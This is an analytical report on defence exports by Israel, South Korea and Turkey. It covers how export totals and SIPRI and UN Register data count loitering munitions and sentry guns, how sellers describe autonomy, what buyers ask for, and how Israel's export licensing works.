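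Turkey has published two export totals for 2025. Haluk Görgün, who heads the country's defence procurement agency, first announced $10.05 billion, as Daily Sabah (2026) reported in early January. By the end of the month he had raised the figure to $10.54 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye sets sights on higher defense, aerospace exports* (2026). He also said the agency had begun collecting data on service exports, worth $184 million. Even if only the second total includes those services, they account for less than half of the difference.

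Later figures support the lower total. Anadolu Ajansı's *Savunma ve havacılık ihracatı 11 ayda 9,3 milyar dolara ulaştı* reports exports of $9.3 billion for January to November 2026, up 25 per cent on the same months of 2025, and $11.85 billion for the latest twelve months. That growth rate implies about $7.4 billion for January to November 2025. Subtracting $9.3 billion from $11.85 billion leaves about $2.55 billion for December 2025, so the total for 2025 was roughly $10 billion.

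### Why the totals cannot be added or compared

Turkey's $10 billion total counts exports, while Israel's $19.2 billion counts contracts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's share in global arms exports rises between 2021-25* (2026) takes its monthly figures from the Turkish Exporters' Assembly, which records goods as exporters declare them to customs. Görgün separately reported $17.9 billion in new deals for 2025. Measured by deals, Turkey sold nearly as much as Israel that year, whereas comparing Turkey's exports with Israel's contracts would make Israel's sales look almost twice as large.

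SIPRI measures the trade differently, using a trend-indicator value (TIV) that reflects the military capability transferred, regardless of the price. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* explains that researchers start with a core set of weapons whose production costs they know, then place other weapons on the same scale by comparing features such as weight, speed, range, payload and type of electronics. A new American F-15 Advanced Eagle fighter is worth 75 million units and a South Korean K9 howitzer 4.5 million, so one aircraft counts for nearly seventeen howitzers. A weapon that another army has already used counts for 40 per cent of a new one.

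Suppose a government signs a $300 million contract in December 2025 for loitering munitions, spare parts and three years of training, with delivery in 2027. A system like Israel's would count the whole $300 million in 2025. Customs would record the munitions and parts when they were shipped in 2027, but probably not the training. SIPRI would also record the deal in 2027, but it would count only the munitions and assign them a value that isn't based on the contract price. Adding contracts to deliveries would count the same munitions twice. If the buyer cancelled in 2026, the total already published for 2025 might still include the contract, while customs and SIPRI would record nothing.

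Gifts cause the opposite problem, because SIPRI counts donated weapons in full, while a seller's contract total may leave them out since they were not sold. SIPRI warns against comparing TIV with sales values or the value of export licences. It recommends using TIV to measure trends over time and percentage shares.

Much of the remaining difference between the Turkish and SIPRI figures comes from what they cover. Görgün named the United States, Britain and Slovakia as the largest recipients of Turkish exports in 2025, but none of them is among Turkey's top three customers in SIPRI's data. Both lists may be right, because the Turkish total is for one year and covers the whole defence and aerospace sector, including ammunition and aircraft parts as well as complete weapons. SIPRI's data cover five years and leave out ammunition and most components.

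In customs records, an exporter's figures for drones can disagree with the importer's, as often happens with small arms. Small Arms Survey's *Data sources and caveats* explains that the small arms figures disagree because countries value goods differently, some include goods that only pass through their ports, and many report their arms shipments incompletely or not at all.

### The fall in Israeli drone contracts

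Israel breaks down its contracts by product category, which makes its figures the most detailed of the three countries. Drones made up 25 per cent of contracts in 2022, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023), but only 4 per cent in 2025. Multiplying each percentage by the total for that year gives the value of each category. The figures for 2024 come from the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2025).

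| Contracts signed, in billions of dollars | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 12.5 | 14.8 | 19.2 |
| Drones | 3.1 (25%) | 0.1 (1%) | 0.8 (4%) |
| Missiles, rockets and air defence | 2.4 (19%) | 7.1 (48%) | 5.6 (29%) |
| Weapon stations and launchers | 0.6 (5%) | 0.3 (2%) | 1.2 (6%) |
| Ammunition and armaments | 0.5 (4%) | 0.4 (3%) | 0.2 (1%) |

The value of new drone contracts fell by about three-quarters between 2022 and 2025. It was even lower in 2024, then partly recovered. The ministry rounds to whole percentages, so a reported 1 per cent could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was therefore somewhere between threefold and twelvefold.

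Companies may have spent 2025 building drones that customers ordered in 2022, so the fall doesn't show that Israel delivered fewer drones in 2025. It is also weak evidence of falling demand, because a few large drone deals could have produced the 2022 peak. Contracts worth more than $100 million made up nearly half of the 2022 total, and buyers who had just placed large orders would have had little reason to order again soon.

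It is even less informative about autonomy. The ministry's announcements don't define their categories. The drone category presumably includes unarmed surveillance aircraft, and it may not include loitering munitions. A Harop has wings and a camera like a drone but explodes like a missile, so an official could reasonably classify it as a drone, a missile or ammunition. Israel signed at most about $0.8 billion of contracts for loitering munitions in 2025 if they count as drones, but the ceiling is about $5.6 billion if they count as missiles. In the second case, their sales could have risen sharply while the drone category shrank.

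SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* also notes that better guidance, engines and payloads are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles, so the two are becoming harder to tell apart. Israel's defence ministry would have to publish its definitions, or list loitering munitions separately, to show which export category includes them.

### What SIPRI and the UN Register count

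SIPRI states that it treats loitering munitions and other one-way attack drones as missiles. It sets a minimum weight for guided bombs but not for powered missiles, so even the seven-kilogram Kargu should qualify. Reusable drones count only if they weigh at least 150 kilograms when loaded, so SIPRI's totals leave out small quadcopters that drop grenades and fly home, however many an army imports.

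An earlier version of SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, with examples from 2021, used a lower threshold, counting drones of 20 kilograms or more, and did not mention loitering munitions. SIPRI says it backdates changes to its valuation system, which should keep trends within the current database comparable. However, old and new publications may still cover different sets of weapons.

SIPRI leaves out sentry guns because of where soldiers mount them. It counts a turret for an armoured vehicle if the turret carries a gun of at least 12.7 millimetres, the usual calibre of a heavy machine gun. The same gun on a wall or a border post falls under the rule for artillery, which requires at least 100 millimetres. SIPRI therefore doesn't count a Super aEgis II with a heavy machine gun, even the version that could fire by itself.

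The United Nations asks governments to report each year's arms transfers to its Register of Conventional Arms. *Armed uncrewed systems*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), quotes the register's two entries for armed drones. One covers fixed-wing drones that engage targets "by employing guided missiles, unguided rockets, bombs" or other weapons. The other covers rotary-wing drones that employ similar weapons and have a built-in aiming system. The TB2 clearly fits the first entry. It is less clear whether a loitering munition fits either, because the drone is itself the bomb. UNODA describes loitering munitions on the same page but doesn't assign them to either entry.

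A government could report a loitering munition to the UN Register of Conventional Arms as a missile. The Register's missile category includes remotely piloted vehicles that behave like missiles, but only if their range is at least 25 kilometres, so a Harop would qualify but a Kargu, with a range of 10 kilometres, would not. The category excludes ground-to-air missiles unless they are portable, so Iron Dome and M-SAM II are missing from the Register, although SIPRI counts both. Sentry guns are far below the Register's 75-millimetre minimum calibre for artillery, though a government may voluntarily report heavy machine guns as light weapons.

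Neither SIPRI nor the Register records software upgrades. SIPRI excludes technology transfers and support services, and the Register's categories describe physical weapons. If a customer bought the autonomous mode from IAI for Mini Harpys it already owned, neither would list the sale. The Israeli ministry might count the contract, but its totals would not show the upgrade separately.

The records also have no field for noting an autonomous mode when a weapon is first sold. For each deal, SIPRI lists the weapon's designation and description, the numbers ordered and delivered, the years of order and delivery, and comments. The comments may mention the price or intended use, but no field shows whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The Register and the Israeli categories sort weapons by physical type, and the published Turkish and South Korean totals don't separate out autonomous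 weapons either. Nothing in SIPRI's published method for calculating TIV would give a munition a higher value for choosing its own targets.

Governments would have to agree to add a field to the Register. According to a UN transcript, at least one delegation told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it was sceptical of attempts to expand the Register's scope. Even with a new field, each government would decide for itself whether its weapon was autonomous, and the dispute over the SGR-A1 shows how much these judgements can differ.

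### Known transfers by named system

The best substitute is to list the weapons by name, look up who has bought each one, and add what is known about its functions. For missiles and air defence, SIPRI's deal-by-deal records are the place to start, because they identify weapons by designation. For sentry guns and vehicle protection systems, buyers have to be found through company announcements and press reports. The buyers below are the ones these public sources commonly name, and there may be others.

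| System | Known buyers or users abroad | Within SIPRI's coverage? | Within the UN Register's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | China, India, South Korea, Turkey | Yes, as a missile | Probably, as a missile |
| Harop | Azerbaijan, India | Yes, as a missile | Probably, as a missile |
| Mini Harpy | None confirmed | Yes, as a missile | Probably, as a missile |
| Kargu | An unnamed European NATO state; also found in Libya | Yes, as a missile | Doubtful |
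| Super aEgis II | Qatar, UAE | No | Only as voluntary data on light weapons |
| Iron Dome | United States | Yes, as air defence | No |
| M-SAM II | Saudi Arabia, UAE | Yes, as air defence | No |
| Trophy | Germany, United Kingdom, United States | Not as a complete system | No |

The Harpy is the clearest autonomous weapon on the list, but only four foreign buyers are well known. Two of them, South Korea and Turkey, bought it from Israel before they became large exporters themselves. The TB2, an armed drone that leaves the choice of target to a person, has more than thirty foreign buyers. On this evidence, it has spread further than any other armed drone from the three exporters.

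That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because companies decide which sales become public. Baykar advertises its customers, while Israeli companies often announce a contract without naming the buyer. The Kargu's European customer remains unnamed, although the sale is public. No seller had announced a delivery of the drone to Libya, and its presence there became known because United Nations investigators reported it. The list therefore over-represents weapons that companies advertise or that someone has found on a battlefield.

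A weapon's name also doesn't reliably show which version was sold. The feature that quoted DoDAAM's engineer reported Super aEgis II turrets at three air bases in the UAE, the royal palace in Abu Dhabi and an armoury in Qatar. Software can fire those turrets only if the customer ordered a version that allows it. The same uncertainty would apply to any sale of the Mini Harpy, whose autonomous mode is optional.

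Quantities are even harder to establish. A list of buyers counts a country with a dozen munitions for trials the same as one with several hundred spread across its brigades. SIPRI often has to estimate quantities, and it puts uncertain numbers in brackets. It also leaves out weapons supplied for evaluation, so an army could test an autonomous munition for a year and write its first rules for using one before any sale appeared in the database.

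## What sellers offer and what buyers ask for

Armies buying weapons negotiate over price and delivery dates, and sometimes over what a weapon may do without an operator. They can ask the maker to add a lock, leave out a mode, or make the weapon work after jamming has cut the radio link. Armies seldom publish these requests, so most of the evidence about the bargaining comes from sellers, who publish a great deal.

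### The language of the offer

The phrase "man in the loop" can cover several arrangements and does not necessarily mean that a person decides on every attack. STM gave an unusually clear definition in its 2021 catalogue, in the entry for the Boyga, a drone that drops mortar bombs. The user selects a target on a screen, and image-processing software follows it. A drone that works this way is a semi-autonomous weapon.

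Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, use a finer scale. A person is "in the loop" if they examine each target before an attack or choose from a list drawn up by the software. A person is "on the loop" if the software identifies a target and they only approve the attack or have a short time to veto it. A seller could advertise any of these arrangements as having a man in the loop. The difference matters to the buyer because approving the software's proposals is a different job from searching for targets. Sellers also present the operator's job as easy. Bode and Watts quote an official of the Israeli company Elbit Systems who described work at the control station as "really just dragging and dropping an icon on the screen".

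The term "fire and forget" comes from missiles. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), it refers to missiles that nobody can redirect after launch. Missile engineers may also call such a weapon autonomous, meaning only that it guides itself to a target people assigned beforehand. The United Nations experts who reported on the Kargu in Libya used the phrase "fire, forget and find". The added "find" matters because a drone that has to find its target may also have to choose it.

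"Combat-proven" means that somebody has used the weapon in war, but doesn't specify which of its functions they used. The Israel Ministry of Defense prefers "operationally proven". In its announcement from the Singapore air show in February 2026, its director general, Amir Baram, spoke of technology tested in "complex warfare across seven fronts". The ministry's announcement from a Berlin show four months later, *Amid Record-Breaking Defense Exports* (2026), kept "operationally proven" but didn't mention the seven fronts. In it, Israel's ambassador described a contribution to "German and European security". The Singapore headline advertised "Autonomous UAVs", while the Berlin text listed "unmanned platforms". Two announcements are too few to show that the ministry avoids the word "autonomous" in Europe, and neither explains who chooses the targets.

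Companies seem to advertise autonomy most freely when the target is a machine. IAI has continued to call the Harpy, which attacks radars, autonomous. The Verge reported in 2021 that IAI's website described it as "an autonomous weapon for all weather", according to a copy of the article on an unofficial site, techyes' *Killer robot autonomous drone attack libya un report context*. IAI's 2025 brochure calls it "fully autonomous". At the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris in June 2026, South Korea's Hyundai Rotem showed a turret that detects, classifies and responds to drones autonomously, according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *Hyundai Rotem Unveils AI-Based Multi-Layered Counter-Drone Defense at Eurosatory 2026* (2026). "Responds" may mean jamming as well as shooting.

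Current sales texts for weapons that attack vehicles and people, such as the Harop and the Kargu, emphasize the operator's role more. The Mini Harpy is an exception, because IAI offers automatic engagement of all target types. The general pattern suggests that sellers expect buyers, or the public, to object more to a machine choosing a person than to a machine choosing a radar. This distinction is less clear in practice, because a radar often has a crew.

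### The Kargu, 2017 to 2026

When STM launched the Kargu-2 at a trade show in 2017, Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) reported that it flew reconnaissance missions "in autonomous or manual modes to neutralize threats". This could mean that only the flying was autonomous, or that the attack was too.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, asked the Turkish government to explain a promotional video that STM released in April 2018. In the video, STM advertised an ability "to autonomously Fire-and-Forget through the entry of the target coordinates". A soldier who enters coordinates has chosen the place, and the drone only has to reach it. However, STM had also told the newspaper *Hürriyet* that it would use artificial intelligence and facial recognition to locate targets. Software would then decide whether a face in the drone's footage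 belonged to the person the army wanted. Facial recognition was only planned, and neither STM's 2021 catalogue nor its current product page mentions it.

In March 2021, United Nations experts reported that Kargu-2 drones in Libya "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", according to UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. Turkish officials denied that the drone attacks autonomously. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's procurement agency, said that in the Turkish system "issuing the final order works very clearly", according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But he was describing the Turkish armed forces' procedure, whereas UNIDIR names Libya's Government of National Accord as the user. Özgür Güleryüz, chief executive of the drone's manufacturer, STM, spoke about the drone itself and stressed the role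 of "a manual operator pressing a button", as EurAsian Times reported.

On 21 July 2021, STM (2021) announced its first export contract for the Kargu, with an undisclosed customer. This was more than a year after the reported attack in Libya, so the drones there probably came from Turkish military stocks or through some other unannounced transfer. The catalogue in which STM says that the operator "fully" performs the strike appears to date from August 2021. STM may have added that statement because of the controversy, because foreign customers wanted it, or both. The company said it had upgraded the drone since 2018 based on "direct feedback from multiple end users", which could have concerned the operator's role or a feature such as battery life.

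The same catalogue contains offers that are hard to reconcile with that sentence. STM listed both "Automatic Target Selection" and "User-Assisted Target Selection In The Air" for its radio seeker, which it said worked with the Kargu. It also offered Kerkes, a software package that lets drones fly missions without satellite navigation or a radio link. Without a link, a drone can attack only a target that the operator chose earlier or one that software chooses. STM did not say that Kerkes missions include attacks, and they may be reconnaissance flights.

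By 2025 STM was using both vocabularies in a single statement. In a press release about a field test, it quoted Güleryüz calling the Kargu with its radio seeker "a fully autonomous, smart electronic warfare solution". He then said that the drone had located the pilot of a hostile drone and dived "under operator control". Both descriptions can be true if "fully autonomous" refers to finding the signal and flying towards it.

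STM's newest brochure, apparently from May 2026, no longer contains the sentence about the operator fully performing the strike. It uses "man-in-the-loop" only for attacks with the radio seeker. STM may just have shortened the text, since the sentence remains on its product page. That page's web address still contains the word "autonomous". A buyer that wants a guarantee of the operator's role would need to put it in the contract, because STM can change its website at any time.

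The wording matters to more buyers than have been publicly named. More than ten countries use the Kargu with its anti-personnel warhead, according to Army Recognition's *Turkish company STM exports first Kargu kamikaze drone equipped with new warhead* (2025), and one of them returned to buy an armour-piercing version. If that is right, the Kargu has more users than the Harpy has well-known foreign buyers, though hardly any of the Kargu's users have been publicly identified.

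### What comes with the weapon

South Korean companies offer fast delivery. SIPRI reports that the first ten K2 tanks and 24 K9 howitzers reached Poland three months after it signed the contract. Laird (2026), in *South Korea as a Middle Power*, puts the usual wait for comparable Western weapons at three to five years. He describes the South Korean offer as a package of competitive prices, fast delivery and industrial partnership, with state-supported export finance.

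The partnership often includes a factory. In February 2026 Hanwha broke ground on a plant in Romania, where it aims for up to 80 per cent local content and plans to involve more than thirty Romanian companies. It promised to invest a fifth of the value of a rocket-launcher contract in Estonian industry, and it is building all 129 of Australia's Redback infantry fighting vehicles in the state of Victoria. In a Hanwha press release, Michael Coulter, one of the company's executives, called this "building sovereign capabilities together with our partners". Such offers don't always succeed. Laird notes that Hanwha also offered Australia submarines within seven years of signing, but Australia preferred the nuclear-powered ones it was to get through its alliance with the United States and Britain.

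Almost all of these deals are for crewed weapons, so they show how South Korea sells weapons but not which autonomous ones it sells. Fast delivery would be a particular problem if the weapon could choose targets. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, divide a typical purchase into six phases, the second of which is specifying technical requirements. They argue that an army should settle principles of responsible use in that phase, before it invites bids, because adding them later is harder. A weapon that arrives three months after signature already exists when negotiations start, so the buyer can choose among the installed modes, but the maker has little time to redesign them and the buyer has little time to test the software on its own terrain.

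South Korea also attaches few political conditions. According to the Washington Institute's *South Korea and the Middle East's Defense Localization Drive*, Seoul does not comprehensively monitor end use (what happens to weapons after delivery) or impose political restrictions like those Washington places on the use of American weapons. The article presents this as an attraction for Gulf governments, which can also reduce their exposure to European measures such as Germany's embargo on Saudi Arabia by buying South Korean weapons. The comparison is with the United States, whose conditions are unusually demanding, so South Korean contracts may still contain some conditions.

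Turkey's STM will connect the munitions in its European deal, the Kargu and the smaller, fixed-wing Alpagu, to the buyer's battle-management software, according to the defence publication Janes. Such software can determine which officer sees a possible target and whose approval the system requests before an attack. A seller that sets up this software could influence the buyer's practice more than its product descriptions do, although the buyer may insist on its own procedures.

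In Berlin, Israel's ambassador proposed that Germany and Israel develop and produce weapons jointly. German engineers who helped write the targeting software would know what a weapon could do without an operator, whereas a buyer of the finished weapon would have to ask the seller.

### The firing lock on the Super aEgis II

The best-known case of buyers asking for more human control is the password lock on DoDAAM's sentry gun. The story goes back to a 2015 BBC article by Simon Parkin, which SIPRI cites in its 2017 study. Prospective users reportedly worried that the original gun, which could warn intruders aloud before firing by itself, might make mistakes. DoDAAM responded by giving it three modes:

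- In the first, an operator has to unlock the gun and fire it by hand.
- In the second, the gun operates by itself while a person watches and can override it.
- In the third, the gun operates by itself and nobody supervises it in real time.

According to DoDAAM, all its customers at the time had set the gun to the first mode.

If SIPRI's description is right, DoDAAM kept automatic firing and let the customer decide whether to use it. A gun with all three modes therefore meets the test in paragraph 25.

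The evidence for the customers' preference is weaker than the claim's frequent repetition suggests. SIPRI relies on the same article for the complaint, the redesign and the customers' settings, and the article relied on the maker, DoDAAM, for the settings. DoDAAM had a commercial interest in presenting its customers as careful. It also had few customers, and SIPRI's map shows only Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as foreign users of sentry guns. Customers could also have changed the settings after the interview.

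The customers wanted a person to control the firing because they feared mistakes. Their motive was partly selfish, since the guns reportedly guarded air bases, an armoury and a palace, where the people most likely to walk in front of them were the owner's own soldiers and staff. The same buyers might worry less about a loitering munition over enemy territory, where a mistake would kill somebody else. The case therefore shows that some buyers wanted human control over guns close to home, but it is weak evidence of what they would want for weapons they send far away.

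It does show that the preference came before the talks in Geneva had produced any rule. In 2015 the parties to the CCW had held only informal meetings on autonomous weapons, and the GGE did not yet exist. The public debate about "killer robots" may have influenced the customers, but there was not yet an agreed text that could have done so.

Customers can also bargain in the other direction. StrategyPage reported that DoDAAM would modify most of the safety features on request, which suggests that the company was selling whatever degree of control the customer wanted.

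### Asking for a human decision and for resistance to jamming

Starting in the 1990s, Germany, Britain and the United States worked on loitering munitions that could attack without an operator, but they cancelled all of them before they entered service. Cost and technical problems contributed, but SIPRI names controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

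SIPRI concludes that these cancellations allowed Israel to dominate sales of this type of weapon. In 2017 it identified only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets with complete autonomy, all of them Israeli. One was the Harop, which IAI now advertises with a man in the loop. SIPRI's listing suggests that some Harops may also have an autonomous mode. SIPRI adds that in weapons with both modes, the autonomous one seemed to be only for attacking air defences.

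Since then, jamming has given armies a reason to want weapons that depend less on a radio link. Operators can still choose the target, because engineers can deal with jamming in several ways. STM's *KARGUFPV Kamikaze UAV* describes a newer attack drone with one of these, an "autonomous terminal diving capability" that uses computer vision. STM also offers the drone with a fibre-optic cable, which carries the operator's commands without radio.

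| Way of coping with jamming | Example | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellite signals | An add-on pod for the Kargu | The operator, over a radio link that jamming can still cut |
| Sending commands through a cable | KarguFPV with fibre-optic cable | The operator, for as long as the cable holds |
| Finishing the dive by computer vision | KarguFPV | The operator, if the operator marks the target before the link fails |
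| Searching and attacking without a link | Harpy; Mini Harpy in autonomous mode | Software, within limits that people set before launch |

All four would meet a tender that requires only "operation under jamming". The wording of the requirement can therefore determine how much control the buyer keeps, even if its drafters are not thinking about autonomy. Sellers have an incentive to suggest the fourth. Bode and Watts quote the head of AeroVironment, an American maker of loitering munitions, as saying that "greater levels of autonomy" would reduce the effect of electronic countermeasures.

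A requirement for human control can be equally loose. If a tender required that the operator be able to confirm every strike, a Mini Harpy would qualify, because one of its modes allows this. To exclude the other mode, the army would have to require that the munition not begin an attack until an operator has confirmed that particular target during the flight. It would also have to specify what happens if the link fails before then, for example that the munition flies to a safe area and destroys itself. The army could then test the munition against dummy vehicles and refuse delivery if it attacked one without confirmation.

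Goussac and Boulanin similarly recommend that armies turn principles into "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" and keep enough expertise to check suppliers' claims themselves. They also want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. But they found it difficult to establish how governments apply their commitments on responsible military AI when buying. Their case studies were Ukraine, the United States and Britain, which are more open about procurement than most customers for Israeli, South Korean or Turkish weapons.

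In a note for a side event at the Geneva talks, SIPRI (2026) identified procurement as the phase when armies specify how people and machines interact and carry out legal reviews. Tenders would therefore be one of the best places to look for the talks' influence. If armies copied wording from Geneva into their requirements, suppliers would have to build weapons to match it or lose the sale. The best-documented request for a safeguard is still the one DoDAAM described in 2015.

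### When buyers become producers

Local production can give a buyer the means to make an autonomous weapon as well as the weapon itself. Azerbaijan is an early example. Bode and Watts report that the Israeli company Aeronautics set up a joint venture there with Azad Systems in 2009, and that the partners extended the licence to the Orbiter 1K loitering munition in 2016. The Orbiter 1K was another of the four munitions that SIPRI identified as capable of attacking in complete autonomy, though it also has a mode with an operator. If Aeronautics included the autonomous mode in the licensed version, a factory in Azerbaijan could build a weapon that meets the paragraph 25 test.

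Azerbaijan can also turn to other suppliers. Janes published a picture of a soldier operating a Kargu drone during a 2024 exercise there. The picture suggests that Azerbaijani officers have seen a Turkish alternative in use, which could help them negotiate with an Israeli company. It doesn't prove that Azerbaijan owns the drone, because the soldier may have belonged to a visiting army.

In India, Elbit and the Bangalore company Alpha Design have reportedly made the SkyStriker loitering munition since 2021, and the Indian army ordered more than a hundred. India already owned the Harpy and the Harop. Bode and Watts cite researcher Dan Gettinger's estimate that the number of countries producing loitering munitions rose from ten in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022. Many of these countries developed their own designs, so licences explain only part of the increase.

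Poland bargains from a stronger position because it buys so much and already has an arms industry. Its "Polonization" policy requires foreign suppliers to involve Polish companies. Hyundai Rotem formed a consortium with the state-owned group PGZ in 2023 to build a Polish version of the K2 tank. Hanwha later set up a joint venture with WB Group to make guided missiles, according to SIPRI. WB Group also makes its own loitering munition, the Warmate. There is no sign that the joint venture covers the Warmate, but WB Group could combine South Korean missile technology with its own drones.

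European Union rules strengthen Poland's bargaining position. Under the SAFE regulation of 2025, the EU restricts financial help for buying weapons if components from outside the Union make up more than 35 per cent of the weapons' estimated value. A South Korean company that wants to keep selling to Poland therefore has a reason to move production, and some technology, there.

The United Arab Emirates has stated the aim most openly. Its Tawazun programme is meant to create an arms-exporting industry, according to the Washington Institute, and the UAE has shown interest in South Korean drone and missile technology. Egypt has gone further, though with a crewed weapon, the K9 howitzer. Under a 2022 contract, Hanwha agreed to production in a factory outside Cairo and transferred fire-control technology to a local company. This technology is used to calculate how to aim the gun, so it is closer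 to targeting than the welding and assembly that usually come first in such deals.

Buyers can use a seller's technology to develop competing weapons. In 2010–14 Turkey and Indonesia together received more than 90 per cent of South Korea's exports of major arms. Turkey then used technology from South Korea's K2 tank to develop its own, the Altay, which SIPRI warns could compete with the K2 for customers. Kenneth Boutin argues in RSIS's *Emerging Suppliers* (2025) that work on other countries' arms programmes gave both Turkey and South Korea an important foundation for becoming exporters.

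The original seller's end-use conditions weaken as a buyer moves from licensed production to its own designs. An Israeli company might license a buyer to make 500 loitering munitions for its own army, on condition that it exports none without Israel's consent and that an operator confirms every attack. If the buyer sells fifty of them to a neighbour without that consent, it breaks the contract, and the licensor can withhold seekers, spare parts or software updates. If the buyer's engineers later design a new munition with their own airframe, camera and targeting software, the buyer can sell it without asking Israel, unless the contract also covers designs derived from the licensed one. Even if the contract does cover them, Israel would have to show that the new design derives from the old one, which is difficult when the engineers reused only their experience.

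The condition about the operator is even less likely to carry over to the neighbour. It governs how the weapon is used, and the neighbour has signed nothing with Israel, so it applies only if the buyer writes the same condition into its own sales contract. A new exporter trying to win its first customers has little incentive to do so. Boutin suggests that newer suppliers may be less constrained by the norms of the arms trade than established ones, but his example is North Korea, which sells to states under international sanctions and is a poor guide to how Poland or the UAE would behave.

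The original seller keeps some influence by supplying components. Boutin points out that parts may cross borders several times during production, sometimes returning to the country that made them. A munition assembled in Azerbaijan or Poland may need an Israeli seeker or a South Korean motor, and the government that licenses the part can block its supply. The seller has less leverage through software once the buyer has the source code. The buyer's engineers could then check for an autonomous mode instead of relying on the maker's brochure, but they could also remove a firing lock that the original seller had built in.

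## Who can permit or stop a sale

A company in Israel, South Korea or Turkey needs an export licence from its government before it can ship a weapon abroad. Officials in all three countries look mainly at who will receive the weapon and for what purpose. None of the three governments is known to treat autonomy as a separate criterion, although each has the legal power to consider it.

### Israel: from registration to resale

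Israel's rules are the easiest to follow because the Ministry of Defense has published an English translation, *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007). The ministry's Defense Export Controls Agency (DECA) applies the law. It would do so if, for example, IAI wanted to sell an Asian army the Mini Harpy, a munition with an optional autonomous mode.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) must first be on the Defence Ministry's register of exporters. It also needs an identification number for a product before marketing it, according to *Revocation of the Encryption Order*, a note by the law firm Shibolet. It then applies for a marketing licence. The law defines marketing so broadly that a conversation can count, even if no sale follows.

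In Israel, an advisory committee recommends whether to grant the marketing licence. Its members come from the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and security services such as the army and Mossad. If the foreign ministry's representative objects and the committee still wants to go ahead, senior officials of the two ministries try to agree. If they fail, a committee of ministers chaired by the prime minister decides. The foreign ministry can therefore force ministers to decide, but it can't veto a sale by itself.

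Once IAI has a deal, it applies for an export licence, and DECA can refuse the licence even though it allowed the marketing. IAI attaches an end-use certificate that gives the final user, the contract, the quantity and the expected use. According to DECA's instructions, the foreign buyer must sign a declaration only if the marketing licence required one or DECA asks for one.

Israeli law lets the Defense Export Controls Agency (DECA) consider the type of equipment, who will use it and for what, and whether the buyer has kept earlier promises. DECA also lists human rights and regional stability among its policy considerations. The law permits DECA to refuse a sale on these grounds but doesn't require it to, and it doesn't mention autonomy.

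Israel's export control law allows conditions on a weapon's technical characteristics and its end use. An official could license the Mini Harpy only without its autonomous mode, or only if an operator confirms each attack. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), would then need another licence before letting the buyer change that use. If the licence names the user, IAI also needs permission before the buyer passes the munitions to anyone else. These duties fall on IAI because Israeli courts have little power over a foreign army. The Defense Export Controls Agency (DECA) can punish the buyer only indirectly, for example by refusing to license spare parts.

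DECA may also inspect equipment to check that it meets the terms of a licence. Before shipment, its staff could test whether a Mini Harpy attacks without an operator's approval. There is no public record of DECA carrying out such a test or imposing a condition about autonomy.

The law also covers upgrades, because it treats modifying a weapon, or training people to use it, as a defence service that needs a licence. IAI would normally need one to add the autonomous mode to munitions it had delivered years earlier, unless the original licence allowed this. DECA may therefore hold records of upgrades that appear in neither SIPRI's database nor the UN Register.

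In sales between governments, the law binds the manufacturer but not the Israeli state. The prime minister's committee must approve sales above a size set in regulations. Agreements between governments made up about $10 billion of the contracts signed in 2025, up from $6.5 billion in 2024, according to Calcalist's *Israel moves to accelerate defense exports as global arms competition intensifies*. Calcalist also reports that defence officials expect countries that rely on Israeli systems to keep closer security ties with Israel. Ministers who share this view have a diplomatic reason to approve a sale.

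Outsiders learn little about individual decisions. The ministry publishes the regions that exports go to and the types of product, but not buyers or refusals. Advoc, a network of law firms, reported that DECA had shortened its deadline for some countries but gave the list of them only to registered exporters. According to Middle East Eye's *Israel arms sales*, Israel's Supreme Court rejected a petition by the lawyer Eitay Mack and a group of activists for details of exports, and also ruled out future petitions.

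### Israel's licensing reform

In November 2025 the director general of Israel's Ministry of Defense, Amir Baram, approved most of the proposals of a committee led by a former director general, Udi Shani. According to the ministry's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025), companies will be able to market most unclassified products to a longer list of countries without a marketing licence, and will apply only for the export licence. The committee also proposed exempting some classified products.

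The Israel Ministry of Defense later called this a "significant easing of export licensing policies". In the same sentence, it promised stronger oversight "to protect classified assets and defense secrets", but it did not mention how buyers use the weapons.

Israel has eased these rules before. Globes' *Israel's Defense Ministry eases arms export rules* reported a change that let companies negotiate sales of unclassified weapons with almost any country. Defense Mirror's *Israel Plans to Loosen Defence Export Restrictions* described a plan to shorten the list of products that still needed approval before companies could market them to 102 permitted countries.

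The ministry is introducing the current reform in stages. In August 2026 a Knesset committee approved the first stage, which shortens the deadlines for registering exporters and granting marketing licences. The wider exemptions were still in draft at that time. Herzog's *Ban on the Import of Goods Produced with Forced Labor* (2026), a law firm's bulletin that also covers arms exports, reports that draft regulations of 28 July would exempt some products above the unclassified level.

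DECA's annual figures don't yet show much effect. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel targets $20 billion in defense exports by next year* reports the numbers that DECA's deputy head, Dov Sadeh, presented in November 2026. The 2025 numbers come from the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Outlines Strategic Defense Export Priorities at DECA Annual Conference* (2025), and the oldest come from Israel National News.

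| Presented in | Marketing licences | New export licences |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (covering the period since October 2023) | 13,497 issued | 5,677 issued |
| November 2025 | 16,566 applications processed | 5,770 applications processed |
| November 2026 | About 16,000 applications processed | About 5,900 applications processed |

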